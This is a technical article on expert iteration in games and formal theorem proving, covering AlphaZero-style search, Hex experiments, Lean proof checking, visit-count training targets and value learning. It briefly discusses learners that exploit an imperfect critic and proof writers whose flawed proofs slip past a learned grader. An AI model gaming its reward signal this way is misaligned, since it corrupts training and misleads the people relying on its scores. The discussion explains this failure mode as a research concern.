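# Expert Iteration with Exact Verifiers in Games and Formal Theorem Proving

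## Learning from labels that can be checked exactly

Expert iteration trains a neural network on answers that the network helped to find. A search program guided by the network uses far more computation than the network alone and usually finds a better answer. The network then trains on that answer, and the improved network guides the next round of search. Researchers have applied the method mostly to board games such as Go and Hex, and to formal mathematics, in which people write proofs in a language that lets a computer check each step.

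A program can apply the rules of Go to determine who won a finished game, and a proof checker can determine whether a finished proof is valid, so nobody has to grade either by hand. Such a program is an exact verifier, meaning that its verdict on a finished attempt is always correct relative to the stated rules or theorem. A proof checker will therefore accept a valid proof even if the theorem is badly worded.

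### Why self-marked answers drift

Suppose a language model answers a hundred arithmetic questions, gets sixty right, and then judges its own answers to select training examples for its next version. If it keeps all the right answers and half of the wrong ones, twenty of the eighty answers in the new training set are wrong, whereas an exact verifier would have kept only the sixty right ones. Because the model rated those twenty mistakes as correct, training on them makes the next version more likely to repeat them and to approve them again.

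Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, describes the general problem. He considers a closed system, one that receives no outside input while it learns, whose performance is judged by an outside observer. The observer's judgement cannot enter the system, so the system has to learn from a substitute such as a reward function or a trained critic. Schaul sets three conditions for improvement to continue: the substitute must stay aligned with the observer, the training data must keep covering everything the observer cares about, and there must be enough computing power. The usual failure is that the learner comes to exploit the critic. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) uses the reward to correct behaviour but has no way to correct the reward itself, despite its reputation for self-correction. This is a position paper with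 no experiments, and it supports its claim that the three conditions suffice for mastering any capability by argument alone.

Schaul's worked example is a closed system for mathematics with an agent, a proof checker and a collection of unproved statements. The agent earns one point for each new proof the checker accepts. He concedes that the example is unrepresentative, because the checker removes most of the feedback problem. The coverage problem remains, since the agent may formulate its own lemmas and has to find useful ones.

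One survey suggests that the quality of the check matters in practice. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that self-improving systems rely on, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own output at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated improvement follows this ranking, and that training on self-generated answers works in code and mathematics but degrades where nobody can check the answers. This is a qualitative reading of a very young literature (three quarters of the papers date from 2026), and it cannot separate the effect of the check from other things that make code and mathematics convenient.

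*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and another, trained as a verifier, grades them. As the writer improves, it produces proofs with flaws that the grader misses. The developers must then retrain the grader on newly labelled proofs, turning to human experts when a case is unclear. A formal proof checker doesn't need retraining because it applies the same fixed rules to every proof.

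### Policy, value, tree and self-play

Most of the vocabulary comes from games, and a small position in tic-tac-toe is enough to introduce it. X is to move:

```
 X | X | .
 O | O | .
 X | O | .
```

X can win at once by playing in the top right corner. The middle right square blocks O's row and leads to a draw if O replies well. The bottom right square loses, because O then completes the middle row.

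A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each available move. Here, a player who moves at random gives each empty square a probability of one third. The value of a position is the average result from that position when play follows a given policy, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) uses both terms in this sense. The value of a position therefore depends on how both sides play. If both move at random, the top right square is worth +1 to X, the middle right +1/2 and the bottom right −1/2, so the position is worth 1/3. If both play perfectly, it is worth +1.

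The game tree contains every way the game can continue, with a position at each node and a move on each branch. From this position, the tree holds only five finished games. X wins two, O wins one, and two are draws. Search means looking through the tree before choosing a move. In Go, the tree is far too large to search in full, so programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows part of the tree through repeated simulations and runs more of them on lines that look promising. Each simulation counts as one visit. A policy network predicts good moves and steers the simulations towards plausible branches. A value network estimates the final result, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end.

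In self-play, one system plays both sides and learns from the result. The result is exact for the whole game but gives little information about any single move. In tic-tac-toe, for example, if X makes a losing move in the bottom right corner and O overlooks the win, the game ends in a draw. Training on this correct result credits the losing move with half a success.

### Proof assistant, tactic and kernel

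A proof assistant is software in which users write mathematical statements and proofs formally and have them checked. Lean is the one that matters most here. The following Lean theorem states that if *p* is true, then *q* follows from "*p* implies *q*":

```lean
theorem use_it (p q : Prop) (hp : p) : (p → q) → q := by
  intro h
  exact h hp
```

The last two lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, a command that carries out one step and may leave new goals to prove. The tactic `intro h` assumes that *p* implies *q*, names this assumption `h`, and leaves the goal *q*. The tactic `exact h hp` applies `h` to `hp`, the given proof of *p*, which proves the goal. If the last line were `exact hp`, Lean would reject it, because `hp` proves *p* and the goal is *q*. Some tactics leave more than one goal. For example, a tactic that splits "*p* and *q*" leaves two.

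As the tactics run, Lean builds a complete proof object, and a small program called the kernel checks it against the statement. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a script or a neural network chose the tactics. A faulty tactic can make a proof fail, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted as long as the kernel is sound.

Theorem proving resembles a game in which the open goals are the position, a tactic is a move, and closing the last goal wins. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) took it up for this reason in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, as a game-like field with a much wider scope than any game. They also noted that a Go player chooses from a finite list of moves, whereas a tactic may contain any mathematical expression, so there are infinitely many possible steps.

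In theorem proving, only successful searches give exact labels, whereas a finished game gives one whichever side wins. When a proof search runs out of time, the statement may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove. Polu and colleagues trained their system to treat goals that the search had visited but not proved as unlikely to be provable, and they acknowledged that some of those goals may have been provable.

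### Verdict, search and supply

Expert iteration with an exact verifier combines three ingredients whose effects are easy to confuse. Exact checking of outcomes keeps false successes out of the training data. A search that outperforms the network guiding it gives the network better answers to imitate. Problems of suitable difficulty ensure that attempts succeed often enough for the network to learn from them.

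AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go from self-play alone, shows how much search contributes. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the finished program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. In the same tournament, its network playing without lookahead rated 3,055. Both players had the same training and the same rules decided their games, so the whole 2,130-point difference comes from search during play.

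Better search does not, however, enlarge the set of problems that a verifier can accept. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, demonstrates this with an agent that repairs small programs over true-or-false values. Over 36,864 paired runs, showing the agent a counterexample after a failed repair reduced the number of calls to the verifier but did not change the range of solvable tasks. The agent could solve a new task only after its permissions changed, and Lu proves that no program allowed under the old permissions could have solved it. Although this is a toy setting, the distinction is still worth making in larger systems, where a rising score can mean that the system finds the same solutions faster or that it solves more problems.

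### An opponent adapts, a theorem does not

In both games and formal mathematics, a program can determine the verdict automatically. Search is also possible in both, because a program can try a move or a tactic, get the exact result and undo it, using only computing time. The two differ in their supply of problems.

In a symmetric two-player game, the learner can play against a copy of itself. Both copies play at random at first, but each game still ends with a winner, so there are labels from the start. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls this a "perfect curriculum" because the two copies improve together, which keeps the opponent at the right level of difficulty. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) attributes the speed of AlphaGo Zero's training to this curriculum, arguing that the system learned in days, where its predecessor had needed weeks or months,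 because its examples ran from easy to hard. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that one change of architecture alone improved playing strength by more than 600 Elo points.

"Perfect" can only refer to difficulty. Two copies of one system have the same habits, so a type of position that neither steers towards will rarely appear in their games, however strong they become. Schaul's condition about coverage therefore applies even in games, where the feedback is exact.

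Unlike a self-play opponent, a theorem stays equally hard throughout training, so a prover that can prove nothing in its problem set gets no proofs to learn from. Polu and colleagues observed that when a statement is too hard for the prover, nothing in the set-up produces easier ones as stepping stones. They concluded that self-play had helped mainly by providing a curriculum without supervision. As a replacement, they gave the prover statements of widely varied difficulty without proofs, some from a generator and some they had formalised by hand. This is practical because writing a formal statement takes much less work than writing its proof, but people or programs have to keep writing new statements.

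### From policy iteration to theorem provers

The underlying idea is older than deep learning. Policy iteration, a standard procedure for decision problems, alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and switching to the moves that look best under that estimate. Approximate policy iteration does the same with a learned function when there are too many positions to list. In 2017 two groups independently added tree search and neural networks to this scheme. Anthony and colleagues named it expert iteration, calling the slow search the expert and the fast network the apprentice, and beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion program, at Hex. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described a program that started from random play and, after three days, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The Hex paper came out after the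 Go paper was submitted but before it appeared in print, and Polu and colleagues credit the method to DeepMind. In 2022 they applied it to Lean, with a language model proposing the tactics, and reported that alternating search with training proved far more than using the same computation for search alone. *Compile to Compress* (2026) applies the method to a prover that learns to repair its own failed proofs, and *OptProver* (2026) to one that moves from olympiad problems to the theory of optimisation.

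In *OptProver*, the first round produced the largest gain and each later round added less, although the prover worked in a formal language throughout. Exact labels evidently do not guarantee continued improvement. The central question about expert iteration is how much these labels contribute compared with the search and the supply of problems. A related practical question is how much of the method still works in fields where no program can check whether an answer is right.

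## Expert iteration: training a network on the results of its own search

Expert iteration grew out of imitation learning, in which a learner copies the decisions of a stronger player. Imitation alone requires a strong player from the start, and the learner has nothing left to copy once it catches up. Anthony and colleagues avoided both limits by combining the learner (the apprentice) with a search to create the stronger player (the expert).

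They tested the idea on Hex, using a nine-by-nine board of hexagonal cells. Players take turns placing stones. Black wins by connecting the north and south edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White wins by connecting west and east. A finished chain for one side blocks every chain for the other, and there are no draws. A program can play out thousands of games quickly.

### One round of the algorithm

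Each round has four steps.

1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them. Anthony and colleagues saved only one position per game, because positions from the same game resemble each other and add little new information.
2. The expert searches from each saved position, with 10,000 simulations in the Hex experiments, and attaches its answer to the position as a label.
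3. A new apprentice trains to predict the label from the position, without any search.
4. The program places the new apprentice inside the search, where its move probabilities steer the simulations. The result is the expert for the next round.

In Hex, the expert in the first round was plain Monte Carlo tree search, which uses only the rules of the game. It finishes each simulated game with random moves and records who won. Labelling takes up most of the running time in every round because one search requires far more computation than one training step. But each label is smaller than a kilobyte, so many machines can search separately and send their results over a slow connection.

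During the search, the exact verifier applies the rules to decide the winner of each simulated game, but no program checks the move that the search recommends as a label. That move can be wrong even when every simulated result is correct, because the search runs only a limited number of simulations. The quality of the search therefore determines the quality of the move labels.

### Two gaps set the speed

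Anthony and colleagues attribute how fast the loop learns to two differences in strength. The first is how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice it uses in its search. This limits how much the next apprentice can gain in one round, since it learns only by copying the expert. The second is how much of that gain the next apprentice loses by copying imperfectly. A longer search makes the expert stronger but produces fewer labels per hour, so the next apprentice copies it less accurately. The designer therefore has to choose the search and the network together.

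In the Hex experiments, the first apprentice trained on 100,000 positions labelled by plain search and then on three more batches of the same size. It then won 87 of 162 games against the search that had labelled its data, even though it chose its moves without looking ahead. The apprentice had caught up with its expert, so learning would have stopped there if the expert had stayed the same. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, but it improved play far more than spending the same time on extra simulations would have. Plain search with twice as many simulations wins only 56% of its games against the original version.

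The expert's lead shrinks as training goes on. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) took networks from three points in one 450-epoch training run in 9×9 Hex and measured how much a tree search of 800 simulations added to each. It added 481 Elo points at epoch 10, 244 at epoch 230 and 171 at the end. Part of this decline comes from the match format. Each pair of players started from every legal opening, many of which heavily favour one side, and such openings decide more of the games between strong players. Still, a short search improves a network less when the network has already learned most of what the search can find.

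### Pooled labels and DAgger

The basic algorithm discards its labels after each round and trains the next apprentice from scratch on new ones. The online version trains on all the labels produced so far, so it can generate fewer new labels per round, update the apprentice more often and thus improve the expert sooner.

Pooling the data links the method to DAgger (dataset aggregation), an older imitation-learning algorithm. A learner that trains only on positions from an expert's games has no examples of the positions its own mistakes lead to. DAgger lets the learner play, labels the positions that arise with the moves the expert would have made, and adds them to a growing dataset. Online expert iteration is DAgger with an expert that gets stronger during training.

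When labels are pooled across rounds, the older ones come from weaker experts. Anthony and colleagues compared a batch version, which made 243,000 new labels in each of three rounds, with two online versions. One online version trained on the latest 243,000 labels and replaced a tenth of them per round. The other kept all its labels and enlarged the dataset by 10% per round. Both clearly beat the batch version. Keeping all the labels worked marginally better than keeping only the latest, which suggests that in Hex the benefit of more data outweighed the harm from weaker labels.

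### One move or a whole distribution

A search produces more than a recommended move. It also records how many simulations it spent on each alternative. Anthony and colleagues compared two ways of turning this record into a label. The chosen-move target names only the most visited move. The visit-distribution target, which they call the tree-policy target, gives each move its share of the simulations:

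```
chosen-move loss        = − log p(most visited move)
visit-distribution loss = − Σ [n(a) / N] · log p(a)
```

Here p(a) is the probability the apprentice gives to move a, n(a) is the number of simulations that began with that move, and N is the total.

Suppose a search splits 10,000 simulations 5,100 to 4,900 between two moves in one position and 9,900 to 100 in another. The chosen-move target treats both positions alike. The visit-distribution target penalizes the apprentice slightly for picking the less visited move in the first position and heavily for doing so in the second, so the network's limited accuracy can go to the decisions that matter. The distribution also contains information about the moves the expert rejected, which is useful because the next expert will use the network's probabilities for every legal move.

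The network trained on the search's chosen moves and the one trained on its visit distributions predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. Yet the network trained on visit distributions was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo, which corresponds to winning about 57 games in 100. Playing strength evidently depended on more than prediction accuracy. AlphaGo Zero and its successors also train on visit distributions.

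### Results against other Hex players

As a baseline, Anthony and colleagues trained the same network with REINFORCE, a method without search that makes the moves of won games more likely and those of lost games less likely. Both methods started from the best network of the imitation stage. Over five training runs each, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and varied little between runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move it recommends and so keeps the network from adapting to a single current opponent. Adding a value network later widened the lead.

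The finished program also played MoHex 1.0, which uses a hand-written theorem prover to discard provably inferior moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the new program won 75.3% of games when MoHex used the same number and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. It won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and an endgame solver, even though MoHex then took more than six times as long per move.

These matches used a 9×9 board, while tournaments usually use 11×11 or 13×13. Anthony and colleagues couldn't test against a newer program, MoHex 2.0, because it had no public installation procedure. It was about 250 Elo stronger than version 1.0 on the 11×11 board. Their results show that a program with no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules could beat a strong specialist program on a small board.

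### The search in AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a single program design for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its loop is simpler than the one in Hex. The expert plays the training games, so every position comes with a search already done. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero drops this test and updates one network continually.

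Its search grows a tree from the current position by repeating the same few operations. A simulation starts at the root (the current position) and follows, at each position in the tree, the move with the highest score:

```
score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · sqrt(N) / (1 + n(a))
```

P(a) is the network's probability for move a, called the prior because it is available before the search begins. Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have taken move a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total number of simulations for all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, a bonus that favors moves with a high prior and few visits. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows slightly each time the search visits another move. Early choices therefore follow the prior, and later ones depend increasingly on the simulation results.

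When the simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds it, and the network supplies priors for its moves and an estimate of the final result. The program carries this estimate back along the path to the root, updating n and Q for every move. This is called backup. If a move has four visits with an average of 0.3 (on a scale where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win), and the new estimate is 0.8, its average rises to (4 × 0.3 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.4. For the opponent's moves on the path, the program records 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is the same estimate from the opponent's side.

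After the last simulation, each move's share of the visits at the root becomes its probability in the policy target. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the general form, in which the program raises each visit count to the power 1/τ before converting the counts to probabilities. Lowering τ, the temperature, makes the distribution sharper. During the opening moves of a training game, the program samples its move from this distribution for variety, and afterwards it plays the most visited move.

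AlphaZero also adds variety by mixing random noise into the priors at the root. Without the noise, a move with a prior near zero might never get a simulation. Silver and colleagues scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game and kept all other search settings the same across games. *Policy Gradient Search* copied the scheme in its Hex experiments, using three quarters prior and one quarter noise.

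The loss function has a policy part, −Σ π(a) · log p(a), where π is the vector of visit shares and p is the network's output. This part is smallest when p equals π. The rest of the loss trains the value estimate on the final result of the game and discourages large weights.

### A search that makes the policy worse

The method depends on the search finding better moves than the network would choose on its own. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) says that a procedure yields a policy improvement if the average value of the moves it chooses is at least as high as the average value of the network's moves, weighted by the network's probabilities.

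AlphaZero's search can fail this test, as a position with three moves shows. The network gives moves A, B and C the priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their true values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the network ranks them in reverse order, and its own policy is worth 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.21. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that a single simulation reveals a move's true value, and it sets c to 1.5. Danihelka and colleagues describe a form of the rule in which an unvisited move counts as a loss, with Q equal to 0, and sqrt(1 + N) replaces sqrt(N), since otherwise every bonus would be zero at the first simulation.

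At the start A has a score of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, B has 0.45 and C has 0.15, so the first simulation goes to A. It returns only 0.1, but the bonus keeps A ahead for one more simulation. The third and fourth go to B, and then simulations alternate between A and B. The score of the unvisited move C is only its bonus, which grows slowly.

| Simulations | Visits to A, B, C | Average value of the visit distribution |
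|---|---|---|
| 0 (network's own policy) | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5, 5, 0 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 7, 6, 0 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 7, 6, 1 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 7, 6, 7 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 17, 13, 70 | 0.48 |

After ten simulations the visits give a training target of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is worth 0.20. That is less than the 0.21 the network would have achieved without searching. The search did learn that B is better than A, but it also took away the tenth of the probability that the network had placed on the best move. Up to the thirteenth simulation the target never rises above 0.20. The fourteenth finally goes to C, the search discovers its value of 0.6, and C collects about 70 of the first 100 simulations. (The hundredth is a tie between B and C, which the table awards to C.)

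A program that stops at ten simulations trains its network in the wrong direction. The policy loss changes the network's raw score for each move in proportion to the difference between target and output, so here it lowers the scores of A and C and raises that of B. If the next network reproduced the target exactly, C would have a prior of 0, its bonus would stay at 0, and no later search would try it, however long. Real networks don't output exact zeros, and root noise gives neglected moves another chance, so the error is rarely permanent. But with priors of 0.01 for C and 0.39 for B, the first simulation of C would still come only after nearly 500 others.

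Root noise doesn't fix the method in general. If all the noise falls on C, the priors for A, B and C become 0.45, 0.225 and 0.325, and the search tries C at the second simulation. If it all falls on A, the search takes even longer to try C. Danihelka and colleagues also point out that noise can harm a network that is already right, because it shifts probability from the best move to worse ones.

Anthony and colleagues' Hex program had a different safeguard. Its selection rule contains an exploration term that becomes infinite for an unvisited move, so the search tries every root move at least once. On a board with 81 cells, this takes less than 1% of the 10,000 simulations. In 19×19 Go, a search of 50 simulations could try at most 50 of the 362 possible moves, including the pass.

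Search can fail because of inaccurate values as well as too few simulations. *Targeted Search Control* states that the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are sufficiently accurate. Suppose the network wrongly values A at 0.7 and further simulations don't correct it. Then the more simulations the search runs, the more its visits concentrate on A, and the closer the target moves to a policy worth 0.1. In an actual game, a deeper search often corrects such an error because some simulations reach the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result. At other positions, the reliability of the values depends on how the value network was trained.

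### Search as regularised policy optimisation

Why do visit counts work at all, when they are only a record of where the search spent its time? Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found that AlphaZero's selection rule, which its designers had arrived at by hand, approximately solves a well-known optimisation problem. The problem is to find the policy y that maximises

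```
Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y),   with λ = c · sqrt(N) / (number of moves + N)
```

The first term is the average value of the policy. The second penalizes departures from the network's priors, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The weight λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so the policy is close to the network's after a short search and depends mainly on the values after a long one.

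Grill and colleagues proved that the move with the highest score is always the one for which an extra visit increases this quantity fastest, so the visit counts move towards the optimum one visit at a time. If the optimum stayed fixed, the difference for any move would be at most (moves − 1) / (moves + N). In the three-move example, this bound is 2/13 after ten simulations, or 15 percentage points. With 362 moves and 50 simulations, it is 88 points, which barely limits the difference.

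They propose calculating the optimum directly. Each move receives the probability λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example after ten simulations, this gives about 0.49 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.07 for C. This policy is worth 0.22, slightly more than the network's 0.21, because C keeps some of its probability even though the search hasn't tried it. The difference is larger after simulation 14, when the search has just found that C is worth 0.6. The visit counts give C one fourteenth of the target, while the exact solution immediately gives it about 40%. The exact policy is worth 0.35, compared with 0.22 for the visit counts.

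The example shows two of the three weaknesses that Grill and colleagues attribute to visit counts, which respond slowly to new information and neglect unvisited moves. The third is that visit counts can express few distributions because their probabilities are ratios of small whole numbers, so five simulations cannot represent a probability of 0.07.

Grill and colleagues tested the change on a scaled-down version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment and searches in that model. The main test was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 possible actions. At five simulations per step, the modified program learned faster than the original and finished well ahead. From about 24 simulations upwards, the two performed comparably on this game. The researchers also applied the change to one part of the program at a time. At five simulations, the better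 training target accounted for most of the gain. At 50 simulations, the target made no noticeable difference, and most of the remaining gain came from using the exact solution to choose moves inside the tree, where positions far from the root still get few visits. The tests covered Atari and simulated control tasks but not board games. The researchers expected the gains to carry over to AlphaZero, which uses the same search.

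### Sampling moves at the root

The exact solution is not guaranteed to do at least as well as the network alone when the search treats untried moves as losses. Danihelka and colleagues designed a search that has this guarantee, provided the values of the moves it tries are correct. They also give a counterexample showing that a search can do worse than the network if it examines only the most probable moves and plays the best of them. Suppose three moves have priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 0, 0 and 1, and the search has two simulations. It tries the first two moves and always gets 0, while sampling a move from the network's priors gets 0.2 on average.

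The solution is to sample the candidates from the network's policy. The program draws a random number for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior. The move with the highest sum is an exact random sample from the policy, and the moves with the *m* highest sums are a sample of *m* different moves. The search evaluates these candidates, adds to each one's sum a term that increases with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest total.

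The proof starts from the move with the highest sum, which the program would play without the value term. On average, this move is worth exactly as much as the network's own policy. Adding the value term can change the choice only if another candidate overtakes this move, and since that candidate had a lower sum, it must have a higher value. Every change is therefore an improvement, whatever the random numbers were. The program must reuse the same random numbers because the comparison has to start from the move that the network would have played.

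In the counterexample, the best move is among the two candidates about 49% of the time. The expected result is at least the network's 0.2 and at most 0.49, depending on how much weight the program gives to the values.

With more simulations, the program must also decide how to divide them among the candidates. It uses sequential halving, which divides simulations equally among the candidates, drops the worse half and repeats. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to chemical plant design, gives an example with 200 simulations. The 16 candidates get 3 each, the best 8 get 6 more each, the best 4 get 12 more each, and the last 2 get 28 more each. The ordinary selection rule is designed to get good results in all simulations, which makes little sense at the root, where simulating a bad move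 does no harm if it helps to identify the best one.

The training target changes as well. The program now gives each untried move an estimate of what the network's policy is worth in this position, instead of the loss assigned by the earlier rule. It then adds each move's value term to the logarithm of its prior and converts the sums back to probabilities. This avoids favoring or penalizing a move for being untried. In the three-move example after ten simulations, C would count as worth 0.21. If the value term is ten times the value, the target becomes roughly 0.19 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.10 for C. This target is worth 0.29, and C keeps nearly its original share.

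A network can safely learn from this target, but playing from it is not always safe. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that the target can leave a large total probability on moves the search has never examined, some of which may lose at once. The paper therefore restricts play to visited moves while still training on the full target. Danihelka and colleagues avoid the problem by playing the one move left after the halving.

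In 9×9 Go, they trained agents with 2 to 200 simulations per move, then compared their strength with every agent using 800. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 simulations or fewer, while the version with Gumbel sampling learned reliably with two. Each curve comes from only two training runs, but the gap is large, since one method learned where the other did not. The same pattern appeared in Ms. Pac-Man, where MuZero failed with four simulations or fewer. With 400 simulations, the new search matched or exceeded the old one in 19×19 Go and chess. The flaw in visit counts therefore matters mostly when there are few simulations relative to the number of moves, and it has little effect on programs that run many.

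### Search without a tree

All these methods store statistics for each position in a tree, which helps only if simulations return to the same positions. When there are many possible moves, or when chance decides what happens next, most simulations reach new positions. *Policy Gradient Search* therefore keeps what the search learns in a neural network. At the start of each game, the program makes a temporary copy of the policy network. Each simulation plays moves from this copy until it reaches a new sequence of moves, and the value network then estimates the result. The program adjusts the copy to make the moves of good simulations more likely and those of bad ones less likely. It uses the AlphaZero rule, with its visit counts, only to choose the first move of each simulation. To save time, it adjusts only the final layers of the copy, which reduces the computation in the backward pass by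 a factor of more than 100.

With six networks in Hex and 800 simulations per move, this search was on average about 65 Elo stronger than one that never adapts its simulations. Tree search was about 20 Elo stronger still. When each of the three searches was the expert in its own expert iteration run, tree search produced clearly the strongest networks and the search without adaptation the weakest. The small differences grew during training because a slightly better expert gives its apprentice slightly better labels in every round, and every later expert starts from that stronger apprentice.

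The treeless program still defeated MoHex 2.0, an opponent that had been out of reach in 2017, on the 9×9 board. But Hex suits tree search well, because its positions recur often and chance plays no part. The experiment shows that expert iteration can work without a tree. It doesn't show whether treeless search would outperform tree search on the problems that motivated it, which have too many possible moves for any tree to revisit.

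## Learning position values from final game results

The value network evaluates the positions where simulated lines stop. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero train it using only the final result of each self-play game as the target.

### One result for every position

When a game ends, the program applies the rules to the last position to get the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then labels every position saved from the game with this result, from the perspective of the player to move. If Black wins a game of Go, positions with Black to move get +1 and those with White to move get −1, even early ones where the game was still level.

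The network's estimate for a position is v, and training reduces

```
value loss = (z − v)²
```

The average of the labels is the estimate that minimises the average squared error. Suppose a position occurs in four games and the player to move wins three of them. An estimate of 1 gives an average loss of 1, while an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.75, the lowest possible. The network therefore learns an expected result. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which was enough for Go, but AlphaZero estimated the expected result because chess and shogi have draws. Beyond the opening, the same position hardly ever comes up twice, so the network averages over positions that it treats as similar.

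The labels are exact relative to the rules that the program applies. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues added a rule that stopped chess and shogi games exceeding a maximum length and counted them as draws, so a player who was slowly winning when the game was stopped got a 0.

### How correct values spread backwards

An untrained network's values are arbitrary, so correct values appear first in positions near the end of the game, where simulated lines of play reach a final result under the rules.

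In a small example game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Under perfect play, the player to move loses when the number of counters is a multiple of three and wins otherwise. Suppose the untrained network values every position at 0, the search looks one move ahead and picks randomly between equally valued moves, and the network learns the exact average label for each pile.

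| Counters left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| After round 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

In the first round, the search finds that taking both of the last two counters wins, so the players always do it. A player facing three counters must leave one or two and always loses. With four counters, the search finds nothing decisive and the players choose at random. The player who moves from four wins the half of the games in which they leave three counters and loses the half in which they leave two, so the labels for four counters average 0.

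By the second round, the network has learned the values of the two positions that the search compares at four counters. The search therefore leaves the opponent three, and every game from four counters becomes a win. The labels for five and six counters also become correct in this round, partly because the rough averages from round one already favoured the right moves.

Search uses knowledge of later positions to find better moves, and better moves produce more accurate results for earlier positions. In a real game this takes far longer, because the network has to generalise between positions, the search tries only some of the moves, and a position that never comes up gets no label. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports that accuracy spread unevenly from later positions to earlier ones in Chomp, a game of removing squares from a grid. The trained program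 agreed consistently with an exact solver only once most of the board was gone.

### An exact verdict on an imperfect game

After round one, the labels for the pile of four counters average 0, although the player to move can force a win. Each label correctly records who won a particular game, but the average measures how well these players do from that position, and they choose at random there.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes policy evaluation, which estimates the expected result of a fixed policy, from control, which looks for the best policy. Training on the final result z is policy evaluation. In games without chance, such as chess and Go, the value under perfect play is always a definite win, draw or loss. Self-play results approach that value only as the players stop making mistakes.

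The final result z is an unbiased sample of a position's value under the players who produced the game. Single results vary widely, but their average has no systematic error. These players differ a little from the ones that compete in matches, because training games include root noise and some randomly sampled moves. The training data also lag behind the current network. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), which introduced MuZero, reports training on the most recent million games in each board game, including games played by networks that had since been replaced.

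### A won position with ten only-moves

Suppose a player has a won position, but on each of the next ten turns only one move (an "only-move" in chess) keeps the win and every other move loses. If the player finds each one with probability 0.95, the chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The player wins about 60% of the games and loses the rest, so the average label is about 0.20, whereas a perfect player would get +1 every time.

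| Chance of finding each move | Games won | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | −0.30 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 0.98 |

Playing more games does not close the gap. With an average of 0.20, single labels have a standard deviation of 0.98, so it takes about 100 games to estimate the average to within roughly 0.1. A million games would only give a more precise estimate of the same 0.20 average.

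This can make the winning line harder to learn. Suppose another move leads to a position that is a draw under perfect play, but from which these players score 0.30 on average because the opponent sometimes makes mistakes. A network that has learned both averages perfectly will steer the search towards the drawn position, which is the better choice for these players. Fewer games then enter the winning line, so the program gets less practice at the ten moves that line requires.

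However, the average label rises steeply with skill, from 0.20 to 0.81 when the chance of finding each move goes from 0.95 to 0.99. Positions later in the line are also easier to judge. At a 0.95 chance per move, a player who has found nine of the ten moves wins 95% of the games, for an average label of 0.90. The search therefore has reasonably accurate values at the end of the line and can improve the earlier moves from there.

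### Targets that do not wait for the result

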